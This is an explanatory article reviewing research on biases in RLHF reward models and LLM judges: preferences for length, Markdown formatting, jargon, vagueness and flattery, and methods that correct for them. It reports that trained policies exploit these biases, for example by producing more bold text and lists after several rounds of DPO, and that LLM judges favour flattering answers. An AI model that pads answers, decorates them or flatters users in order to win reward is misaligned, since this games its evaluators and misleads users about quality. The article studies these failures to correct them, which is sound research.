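Here $r_q$ is the quality score, $r_\ell$ is the length score, and $w(x)$ is a weight that the model computes from the prompt $x$ alone. Ideally, the weight is large for a request to explain and close to zero for the question about garlic. The model learns the weight without prompt labels, from the same comparisons as everything else, so if annotators habitually choose padded explanations, $w(x)$ will reflect that habit.

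| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures, "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures, "length-neutral" pairs | Average of the two failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.622 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Balanced data | 0.591 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Two-headed | 0.579 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Adaptive | 0.632 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Balancing more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive pairs. But Bu and colleagues called a pair length-neutral if the shorter response had won and length-sensitive otherwise, rather than reading the prompts to decide. The garlic question would count as length-sensitive if a longer answer happened to win. Under this definition, a model that always chose the longer response would never fail on length-sensitive pairs and always fail on length-neutral ones. Any correction that makes a model rely less on length should therefore raise the failure rate on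 length-sensitive pairs and lower it on length-neutral ones, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

The last column of the table gives both groups equal weight, so it is less affected by this problem. By that measure, balancing did about as well as no correction. Balancing's overall accuracy is lower mostly because longer responses win more often in WebGPT. The adaptive model has the lowest average failure rate, so it seems to have learned something beyond a different compromise between long and short responses.

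A separate test that doesn't use the split also supports this reading. Bu and colleagues took data from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened one response and shortened the other. The adaptive model was more sensitive to length on forums where people's ratings were more closely correlated with length. The two-headed model was less sensitive than the adaptive model on all four forums. Four forums are a small sample, and people's ratings may be correlated with length because longer posts contain better advice.

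The adaptive model's advantage over an uncorrected model is also unreliable. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other data sets and with two other base models. The adaptive model was more accurate than both other corrections every time, but it beat the uncorrected model in only one of the four repeats. On Stack, for instance, it scored 0.591, while the uncorrected model scored 0.607.

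Bu and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, whose answers averaged 261 tokens. Each cell below gives the win and loss percentages, in that order, and the rest are ties.

| Policy | Average tokens | All prompts | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 198 | 16 / 50 | 12 / 52 | 20 / 48 |
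| Balanced data | 125 | 25 / 45 | 20 / 56 | 30 / 34 |
| Two-headed | 206 | 28 / 31 | 26 / 40 | 30 / 22 |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37 / 28 | 40 / 30 | 34 / 26 |

The adaptive policy won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt while giving shorter answers than its opponent, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain its success. That preference might explain part of the balanced policy's losses, but the balanced policy lost slightly more often than it won even on length-neutral prompts, where balancing should have helped most. Its answers were much shorter than the starting model's, which suggests that balancing did more than remove a preference for length.

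### How balancing creates a new bias

Suppose a data set has 100 comparisons on explanation prompts, where the longer answer won 80 times, and 100 on factual prompts, where it won 50 times. In total, longer answers have 130 wins and 70 losses. To equalize wins and losses, a developer deletes 60 of the wins at random, so each win has a 54% chance of staying.

On explanation prompts, about 43 of the longer answer's 80 wins remain, against 20 losses, so its win rate drops to 68%. On factual prompts, about 27 of its 50 wins remain, against 50 losses, so its win rate drops to 35%. The factual comparisons had no length pattern before, but now they favour shorter answers.

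| | Explanation prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original win rate of longer answers | 80% | 50% |
| After random deletion until the total is even | 68% | 35% |
| After balancing within each prompt type | 50% | 50% |
| Best fit to the original data with one length weight for all prompts | 65% | 65% |

Random deletion lowers the longer answer's reward lead by 0.62 on both kinds of prompt, from 1.39 to 0.77 and from 0 to −0.62, so it works like a fixed length penalty. Optimization then magnifies the effect. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially gave long and short factual answers equally often would end up giving the longer one about once in 490 answers.

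Balancing within each prompt type avoids the new bias. The developer deletes 60 explanation pairs in which the longer response won, leaving 20 won by the longer response and 20 by the shorter, and keeps all the factual pairs. But this also removes the preference for longer explanations, which was the only thing a model could learn about length from the data.

If the data are left unchanged, a reward model with a single length weight would fit the overall win rate of 65%, giving longer answers too much credit on factual prompts and too little on explanation prompts. A model whose length weight depends on the prompt can fit the win rate for each type of prompt. The original data then need no balancing, provided that the 80% win rate on explanation prompts reflects a preference worth learning and not partly a habit of choosing padded answers.

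### Judging answers as if they were the same length

A preference for length also distorts the tests that researchers use to compare policies. In AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when they asked it to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

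Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit the judge's choices with

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

where the $\theta$ terms measure the general quality of model $m$ and baseline $b$, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and the last term allows for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The function tanh levels off, so an extra 100 tokens matter less when the gap is already large. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the baseline's results for concise and detailed answers moved much closer together, to 41.9% and 51.6%.

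The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). Because Arena voters see the answers at full length, the better match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favors length more than people do, but it is weak evidence about whether people favor length at all.

The length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the same for every instruction, so the correction also removes credit for length on instructions that call for a long answer. A policy that shortens its explanations as much as its factual answers therefore loses less on the corrected score than it would with readers who wanted the detail. Several newer length-correction methods rely on this score for their main results.

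### Curves, edited pairs and a preference without a tilt

A fixed penalty per token assumes that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small neural network to predict a response's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. If reward rises by 1 point over the first 100 tokens and then stays level, a penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the rise but overpenalizes a 300-token answer by 2 points.

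Their method, FiMi-RM, alternates between updating this network and training the reward model to be uncorrelated with the network's predictions. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer response was preferred and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the others. Overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop does not mean the model judges responses less well, because a model could score 100% on those pairs by counting tokens.

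Policies trained with DPO on labels from the corrected reward model wrote responses averaging 174 tokens instead of 254. Their length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and their ordinary win rate, which is not adjusted for length, rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. The fitted curve still does not depend on the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether reward and length should be uncorrelated.

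Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses in two ways to separate length from content. Some versions kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but lost details or accuracy. They then checked whether changing only the length of one response in a pair reversed a reward model's choice between the two. In 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs, more than half of the length edits reversed the choice.

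For these pairs, Kim and colleagues added training examples in which the response that had won only because of its length now loses, and others in which a response beats a degraded version of itself of the same length. This test shows that the reward model relies on length, but it does not show what annotators would have chosen. The researchers also started only from pairs in which the longer response had won, so they could not find responses that had won only because they were short.

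The reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Guessing would score about the same, as would be expected of a model that had stopped using length and had little other information to use. Its average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also close to 50% before and after. The policies' length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while their answers became little more than half as long. Their ordinary win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, so much of the improvement depends on the length control.

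All of these methods assume that a preference for length comes from the labels. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The model's scores still correlated with length on a separate benchmark, with a coefficient of 0.53. If that correlation reflects a real preference for length, balancing the average lengths in the training data would not have prevented it.

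Less troubling explanations are possible. A few very long responses could raise the average length of rejected responses even if the longer response won most pairs. The correlation also covers responses to many prompts, and comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine how a reward model should score them relative to responses to other prompts. But a real effect is plausible. Under the leakage Moya and colleagues describe, a reward model could learn to favor length because longer responses usually have more detail.

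Longer responses can earn more reward even without human comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a policy was rewarded for meeting the criteria on a checklist. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them.

Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess, from the reward model's internal representations, which of two responses was longer, and penalised the reward model for making that guess easy. The correlation fell only to 0.47, but the resulting policy still averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and reading comprehension, compared with 63.9% for Bu and colleagues' adaptive model. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per token gave 61.4%, below the starting model's 62.8%. Penalties of this kind can also encourage other faults, including overconfidence.

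### Reward models that mark down long answers

Some recent reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the original correct ones. They measured how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

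| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Padded correct solution preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model could not separate correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually scored the correct one higher once padding had made it longer. The four newer models showed the reverse pattern. Padding the correct solutions lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 points, so it often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reader might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, but hardly when the shorter one is wrong.

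Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This fits the worked example above, in which balancing turned indifference into a preference for short answers. However, the researchers didn't retrain the models on uncurated data, and the language model that padded the answers may have added mistakes or clumsy reasoning as well as words.

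A model's length bias is hard to describe with a single number. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, gave lower scores to padded mathematics solutions, but on RewardBench 2, a broader collection of prompts, its scores had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length. Fein and colleagues corrected each model by finding the direction in its internal representations that separates padded solutions from concise ones, and removing it. This raised the older AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. On RewardBench 2, it cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised Skywork-Llama-8B's slightly, to 0.31.

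## Lists, bold text and headings: a pattern on which people differ

A numbered list often takes more words than a sentence that makes the same points, so an apparent preference for lists may partly be a preference for length. Movva and colleagues control for length by estimating the effect of each feature between responses with the same number of words. They still find that formatting has a large effect on people's choices, but annotators differ more over it than over any other feature.

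### Finding patterns without naming them first

Researchers usually name a feature, such as length, and then test whether people favour it. Movva and colleagues' method also finds the features. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which is a small neural network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features and uses about four for each pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response shows more of it and negative if the second does.

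To interpret a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. One description is "uses Markdown-style formatting" (Markdown is the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text). A second language model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep a feature only if the results correlate with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

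The last step is a regression on the labels:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of the feature when the lengths are equal.

Only this step uses the labels. The features found before it are the data set's measurable preferences, meaning differences between paired responses on which annotators could show a preference. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which response annotators chose. Annotators for two data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more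 in topic. A developer can check for such differences before paying anyone to label the pairs.

The researchers measured predictive accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five data sets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That share ranged from 30% on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness to 93% on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). These figures cover only subjective conversations, because the researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers.

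### How strong the preference is, and who doesn't share it

On LMArena, Markdown formatting raises a response's win rate by 19%. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48%, the largest effect of any feature there. Each figure is the difference in win rate between the response that shows more of the feature and the one that shows less. The more heavily formatted response therefore wins roughly 60% of the time on LMArena, and the response with bullet points wins about 74% of the time in Community Alignment.

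Some annotators choose the other way. Community Alignment records who labelled each pair, so Movva and colleagues could replace the single effect $\beta_j$ with a separate slope for each annotator $a$:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Annotators' slopes follow a bell curve with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. A large $\tau_j$ means that annotators disagree about the feature. For paragraphs instead of lists, the mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42, almost twice the standard deviation for any other feature. If two responses are equally long and one is more prose-like by one standard deviation of the feature, a typical annotator picks the more prose-like one 41% of the time. An annotator whose slope is one standard deviation above the mean picks it 51% of the time, and one whose slope is two standard deviations above the mean picks it 62% of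 the time.

The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This is the share of the fitted bell curve above zero, not a count of people, so it assumes that preferences follow such a curve and could be different if annotators fell into two separate groups. The disagreement itself seems reliable. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and ranked the features by disagreement in each, the rankings had a correlation of 0.77. The preference for lists also varied with annotators' age, education and gender.

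A developer can use these differences to personalise a model. Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model to data from annotators who had labelled few conversations. For each of the other annotators, they then estimated a personal slope for paragraphs against lists from up to 16 conversations, starting from the general estimate. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's remaining choices rose by 1.1%. The gain is small partly because this feature appears in only 16% of pairs. Choosing conversations in which the formatting differed most gave larger gains from fewer examples.

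The researchers chose formatting because they consider it low-risk. A model that learned each person's political preferences in the same way could create an echo chamber.

### From a majority taste to a near-uniform habit

Without personalisation, one reward model is used for everyone, and training can exaggerate the majority's taste. Labels from a model may exaggerate it too. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes examined by Zhang and colleagues, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 for AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two sets of responses came from different models, so the comparison is rough.

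In a cleaner test, the researchers removed the bold text from 200 responses and had preference models choose between the two versions of each. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, with a tie counted as half a win. Four of six open models favoured it at least 95% of the time.

Another of the six was a version of one of those four, retrained on data designed to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Correcting some biases can evidently strengthen another that the developers weren't checking.

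Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used little formatting and trained policies from it using one of their deliberately biased reward models. The table shows how often the trained policies used each format.

| Training method | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
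| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. One-round and three-round DPO used the same total number of prompts, but in the three-round version the policy wrote new responses after each round and the reward model scored them. This gave the policy more chances to learn what the reward model scored highly. Over the three rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. That score adjusts for length but not formatting, so some of the rise may come from the judge's preference for bold text and lists.

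### What deletion would do to each group

Suppose a data set has 1,000 pairs in which a list competes with a paragraph. Annotators who lean towards lists label 820 of them and choose the list 82% of the time. Annotators who lean towards paragraphs label the other 180 and choose the list 38% of the time. These two rates are invented, but together they give lists a 74% win rate, the same as in Community Alignment. The table shows how often each group would get the format it would have chosen.

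| What the policy writes | Readers who lean towards lists | Readers who lean towards paragraphs | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a list | 82% | 38% | 74% |
| A list half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each group's usual choice | 82% | 62% | 78% |

The first row is close to what strong optimisation would produce from the original data. The second is what a developer might get by deleting comparisons that lists won until lists and paragraphs were even, if the starting model used each format equally often. Compared with the first row, the second gives readers who lean towards paragraphs a gain of 12 percentage points and the other, much larger group a loss of 32. Personalisation does at least as well as the other two policies for both groups, but it requires some knowledge of the reader.

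As with length, random deletion distorts the record of what each group wants. To make the totals even, the developer would delete 480 of the 740 wins for lists. The annotators who lean towards paragraphs would then appear to choose lists 18% of the time instead of 38%. A developer who later used the balanced data for personalisation would overestimate how much these people dislike lists. If the developer instead deleted every pair in which only one response has a list, nobody could measure any annotator's preference for lists from the remaining data.

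Zhang and colleagues tried a broad version of deletion, removing every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list. This eliminated 57% of their data. They compared the resulting reward model with an uncorrected one and with a two-output model that separates quality from format. The first two columns of results show how often each model preferred the formatted version of the same answer. The last two show accuracy on RewardBench, excluding test pairs in which only one response used the format.

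| Reward model | Bold preferred | List preferred | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Both corrections made the reward model almost neutral, but only deletion made it less accurate. The experiment doesn't show why, because the researchers did not train a model on a random 43% of the pairs. The drop in accuracy could come from having less data or from losing something specific to formatted responses. The labels came from GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about human readers.

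The two-output model needed an adjustment before it worked this well. Bold text appeared in so few responses that many training batches had none, which made the penalty on formatting unstable. The researchers grouped formatted pairs together and skipped the penalty for batches without formatting. Without this adjustment, the version that corrected only for bold text scored 63.3% on difficult chat, worse than deletion.

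Readers disagree about lists, and even a perfectly neutral reward model does not reward using a list for the people who want one. A policy trained on it could therefore still end up in the second row of the earlier table.

### Adjusting the ranking and keeping the votes

Chatbot Arena faced the same problem in ranking models. Its visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and a model could climb the leaderboard by formatting its answers more heavily. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the rankings:

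$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ contains a weight for each. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The regression keeps every vote and estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

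With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, gives weights of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text.

These weights are hard to reconcile with the 19% effect that Movva and colleagues found in votes from the same site. A likely reason is that their regression doesn't control for which model wrote each response. If stronger models also use more Markdown, some of their advantage will look like an effect of Markdown. Style control reduces this problem by estimating a separate strength for each model. But it can also mistake an effect of Markdown for model strength, because the regression has little basis for separating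 the two when a model formats nearly all its answers heavily.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning. They planned randomised trials of length and Markdown. As with AlpacaEval's length correction, the weights don't depend on the prompt, or on the voter, so a helpful list loses credit just as a pointless one does.

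The site, now called Arena, still uses the method but has changed where it applies. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard has defaulted to an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking since August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections of the same kind for votes collected during ordinary conversations, one for a bias towards the answer on the left and one for an advantage that models had when the same company's model had written the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that makes similar adjustments for length, Markdown and loading time.

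Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a model trained on them without a correction still learns the voters' taste for formatting. This matters more now that Arena itself trains a reward model on millions of votes to estimate the scores of new models. Arena's *autoeval scores*, which describes this reward model, notes that different users value different qualities, but the reward model gives each response a single score.

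### Decoration or a reading aid

Whether models should learn people's taste for formatting depends partly on whether formatting helps readers. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices. One, who had asked for stops on a bicycle tour, chose an answer because its list made the route easier to read and understand. A language model compared 5,000 such explanations with the features active in each pair. Of these explanations, 60% mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations therefore contain information about what influenced people, but readers can believe that a list helped them even if it didn't improve their understanding.

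In other cases, the formatting seems to be pure decoration. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model had to assign a news headline to a category. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold, although the answer was too short for bold to make it easier to skim. In another example, GPT-4 ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below a more rigorous one, then ranked it above once the researchers had added bold text. Both examples involve a machine judge, and people may not make the same mistakes.

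Style has different effects in search and chat, which suggests that people's response to formatting isn't only a fixed habit. Such a habit would probably affect both similarly. But search answers differ from chat answers in other ways, such as their links to sources.

None of these projects measured whether formatting helped people understand an answer. A test would have to cover explanations and arguments as well as itineraries, because a list can hide how one point leads to the next. Even if readers understood lists better, some might reasonably prefer paragraphs.

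## Vagueness, jargon and other patterns tested by editing responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues test five features by editing answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. People, reward models and language-model judges choose between the versions. In effect, this applies the invariance test to people and models separately, so it can reveal model preferences that people don't share.

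### Editing each answer twice

GPT-4o first writes an ordinary answer to a question, then rewrites it to add one feature, and then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The test compares only the two rewrites. In an example about exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

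The second rewrite is needed because language models tend to change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this with film reviews in *RATE*. They took reviews that began with a vowel, added typos to 30% of the words, and asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel in a second rewrite, the spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening letter makes no difference.

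Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. The length, structure and jargon questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a good answer needs detail. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged.

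The researchers then calculated two measures for each feature. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a model prefers the version of answer $i$ with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the version with the feature. The ideal skew is the rate at which people pick that version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority of people disagree. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose the feature is a list and there are 100 questions. If people prefer the version with a list for 50 questions and the model prefers it for the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every question.

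### What people and models chose

The four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50% each, and lowest for structure, at 12.6%. The models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models therefore erred by being nearly indifferent to jargon, which people disliked. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the vague version in about 61% of pairs. They chose flattering answers slightly less often than people, who were split about evenly.

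The three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. Going by the agreement rates Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority and 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would agree a quarter of the time. Raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but many of the length and sycophancy majorities could have gone the other way with different raters. Even an excellent reward model would look miscalibrated against such labels.

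### Why jargon wins in the training data and loses in edited pairs

The researchers compared people, models and training data by correlating the difference in a feature between two responses with which response was chosen. In the edited pairs, the average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The average for people combines features they liked, such as structure, with others they disliked, such as jargon.

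In the Skywork sample of training pairs, the correlations for length, sycophancy and vagueness were close to those for people's choices in the edited pairs. Structure and jargon differed:

| Feature | Win rate in training data, when only one response has it | How often people chose it in edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | About 90% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% |

One explanation for the jargon results is that answers full of technical terms are usually better in other ways. They may be more precise, for example, or come from a stronger model. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 20.9% corresponds to a deficit of 1.33 points, and a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a lead of 0.18. If the same people had made both sets of choices, the other qualities of jargon-heavy answers would have to add about 1.5 points, enough to win 82% of comparisons by themselves. Through leakage,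 a reward model may credit some of this advantage to the jargon.

But the same people did not make both sets of choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the training labels human, although most of them came from another reward model. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that a model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the first version, and GPT-4 labelled 8,504. The remaining 13,930 have human labels, but for 6,709 of these the researchers applied a rule that a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and loses if it is benign. In the other 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, the winner is the response that people rated more helpful. The version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used has about 5,000 fewer ArmoRM pairs, which changes these shares only slightly.

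The 65.5% win rate for lists therefore mostly reflects machine-generated preference labels. Earlier attempts to remove biases also affected those labels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that ArmoRM's developers had adjusted its scores to remove a correlation with verbosity, and the GPT-4 pairs come from a data set built to counter biases such as the preference for long answers. Nearly two thirds of the ArmoRM pairs also involve mathematics or programming, where technical terms are more likely to be useful than in a typical question from Chatbot Arena.

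Raters favored structure more often in the edited pairs, perhaps because the edits isolated it from other differences. In ordinary pairs, a factual error or a missed point can outweigh a neat layout, but when two answers have the same content, raters have little besides layout to choose by. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolation also made the features more noticeable. They may have added to this effect by asking raters to pay close attention to "content and formatting" and to justify each choice in writing. A 90% win rate in edited pairs is therefore compatible with a much smaller influence on people's choices in ordinary use.

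### Training on edited pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response and kept the original winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, and for the structure and jargon features they also mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs. They then trained the reward models further on this data.

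These pairs are less tightly controlled than the test pairs, because the winner was already the better response before the edit. A reward model that already scores the better response higher can rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the feature. It learns most from pairs where the added jargon or vagueness has raised the loser's score close to or above the winner's.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points.

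| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The whole improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three features rose by an average of 1.7 points, though none of the three changes is clearly different from zero. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results to training on each alone.

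The models matched people's choices less closely on structure and sycophancy after training because the edited response always loses in the added pairs, whether or not people mind the feature. The models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, so pushing that rate down could only move them away from people. They already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened the gap. A developer who thinks models shouldn't flatter users, whatever raters choose, might count the change in sycophancy as an improvement.

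A similar overcorrection may have occurred in a reward model that its developers retrained to reduce several biases, including a preference for length. When Reber and colleagues tested the model with their double rewrite, they found that retraining had reduced this preference less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, and may have taught the model to penalise complexity.

RewardBench scores hardly changed after training on single features, and fell by about 0.9% after the combined training. These small changes suggest that the models kept their general ability to rank answers, but they are weaker evidence about the policies the models would produce. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement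 learning. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy, so we don't know whether a policy trained with these models would write less vaguely.

### What else an edit changes

The double rewrite cancels side effects only if they are the same in both directions. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is editing, so that side effect cancels. The side effects of changing length probably differ by direction. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a reference to cortisol, so it also contains more information and more technical language. Shortening an answer tends to remove such details.

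The paper's example of vagueness has a similar problem. The vague answer is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific one is in ordinary prose. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. This matters less for the human results. People also preferred structure, so if they rejected vague answers that were better structured, vagueness was probably the reason.

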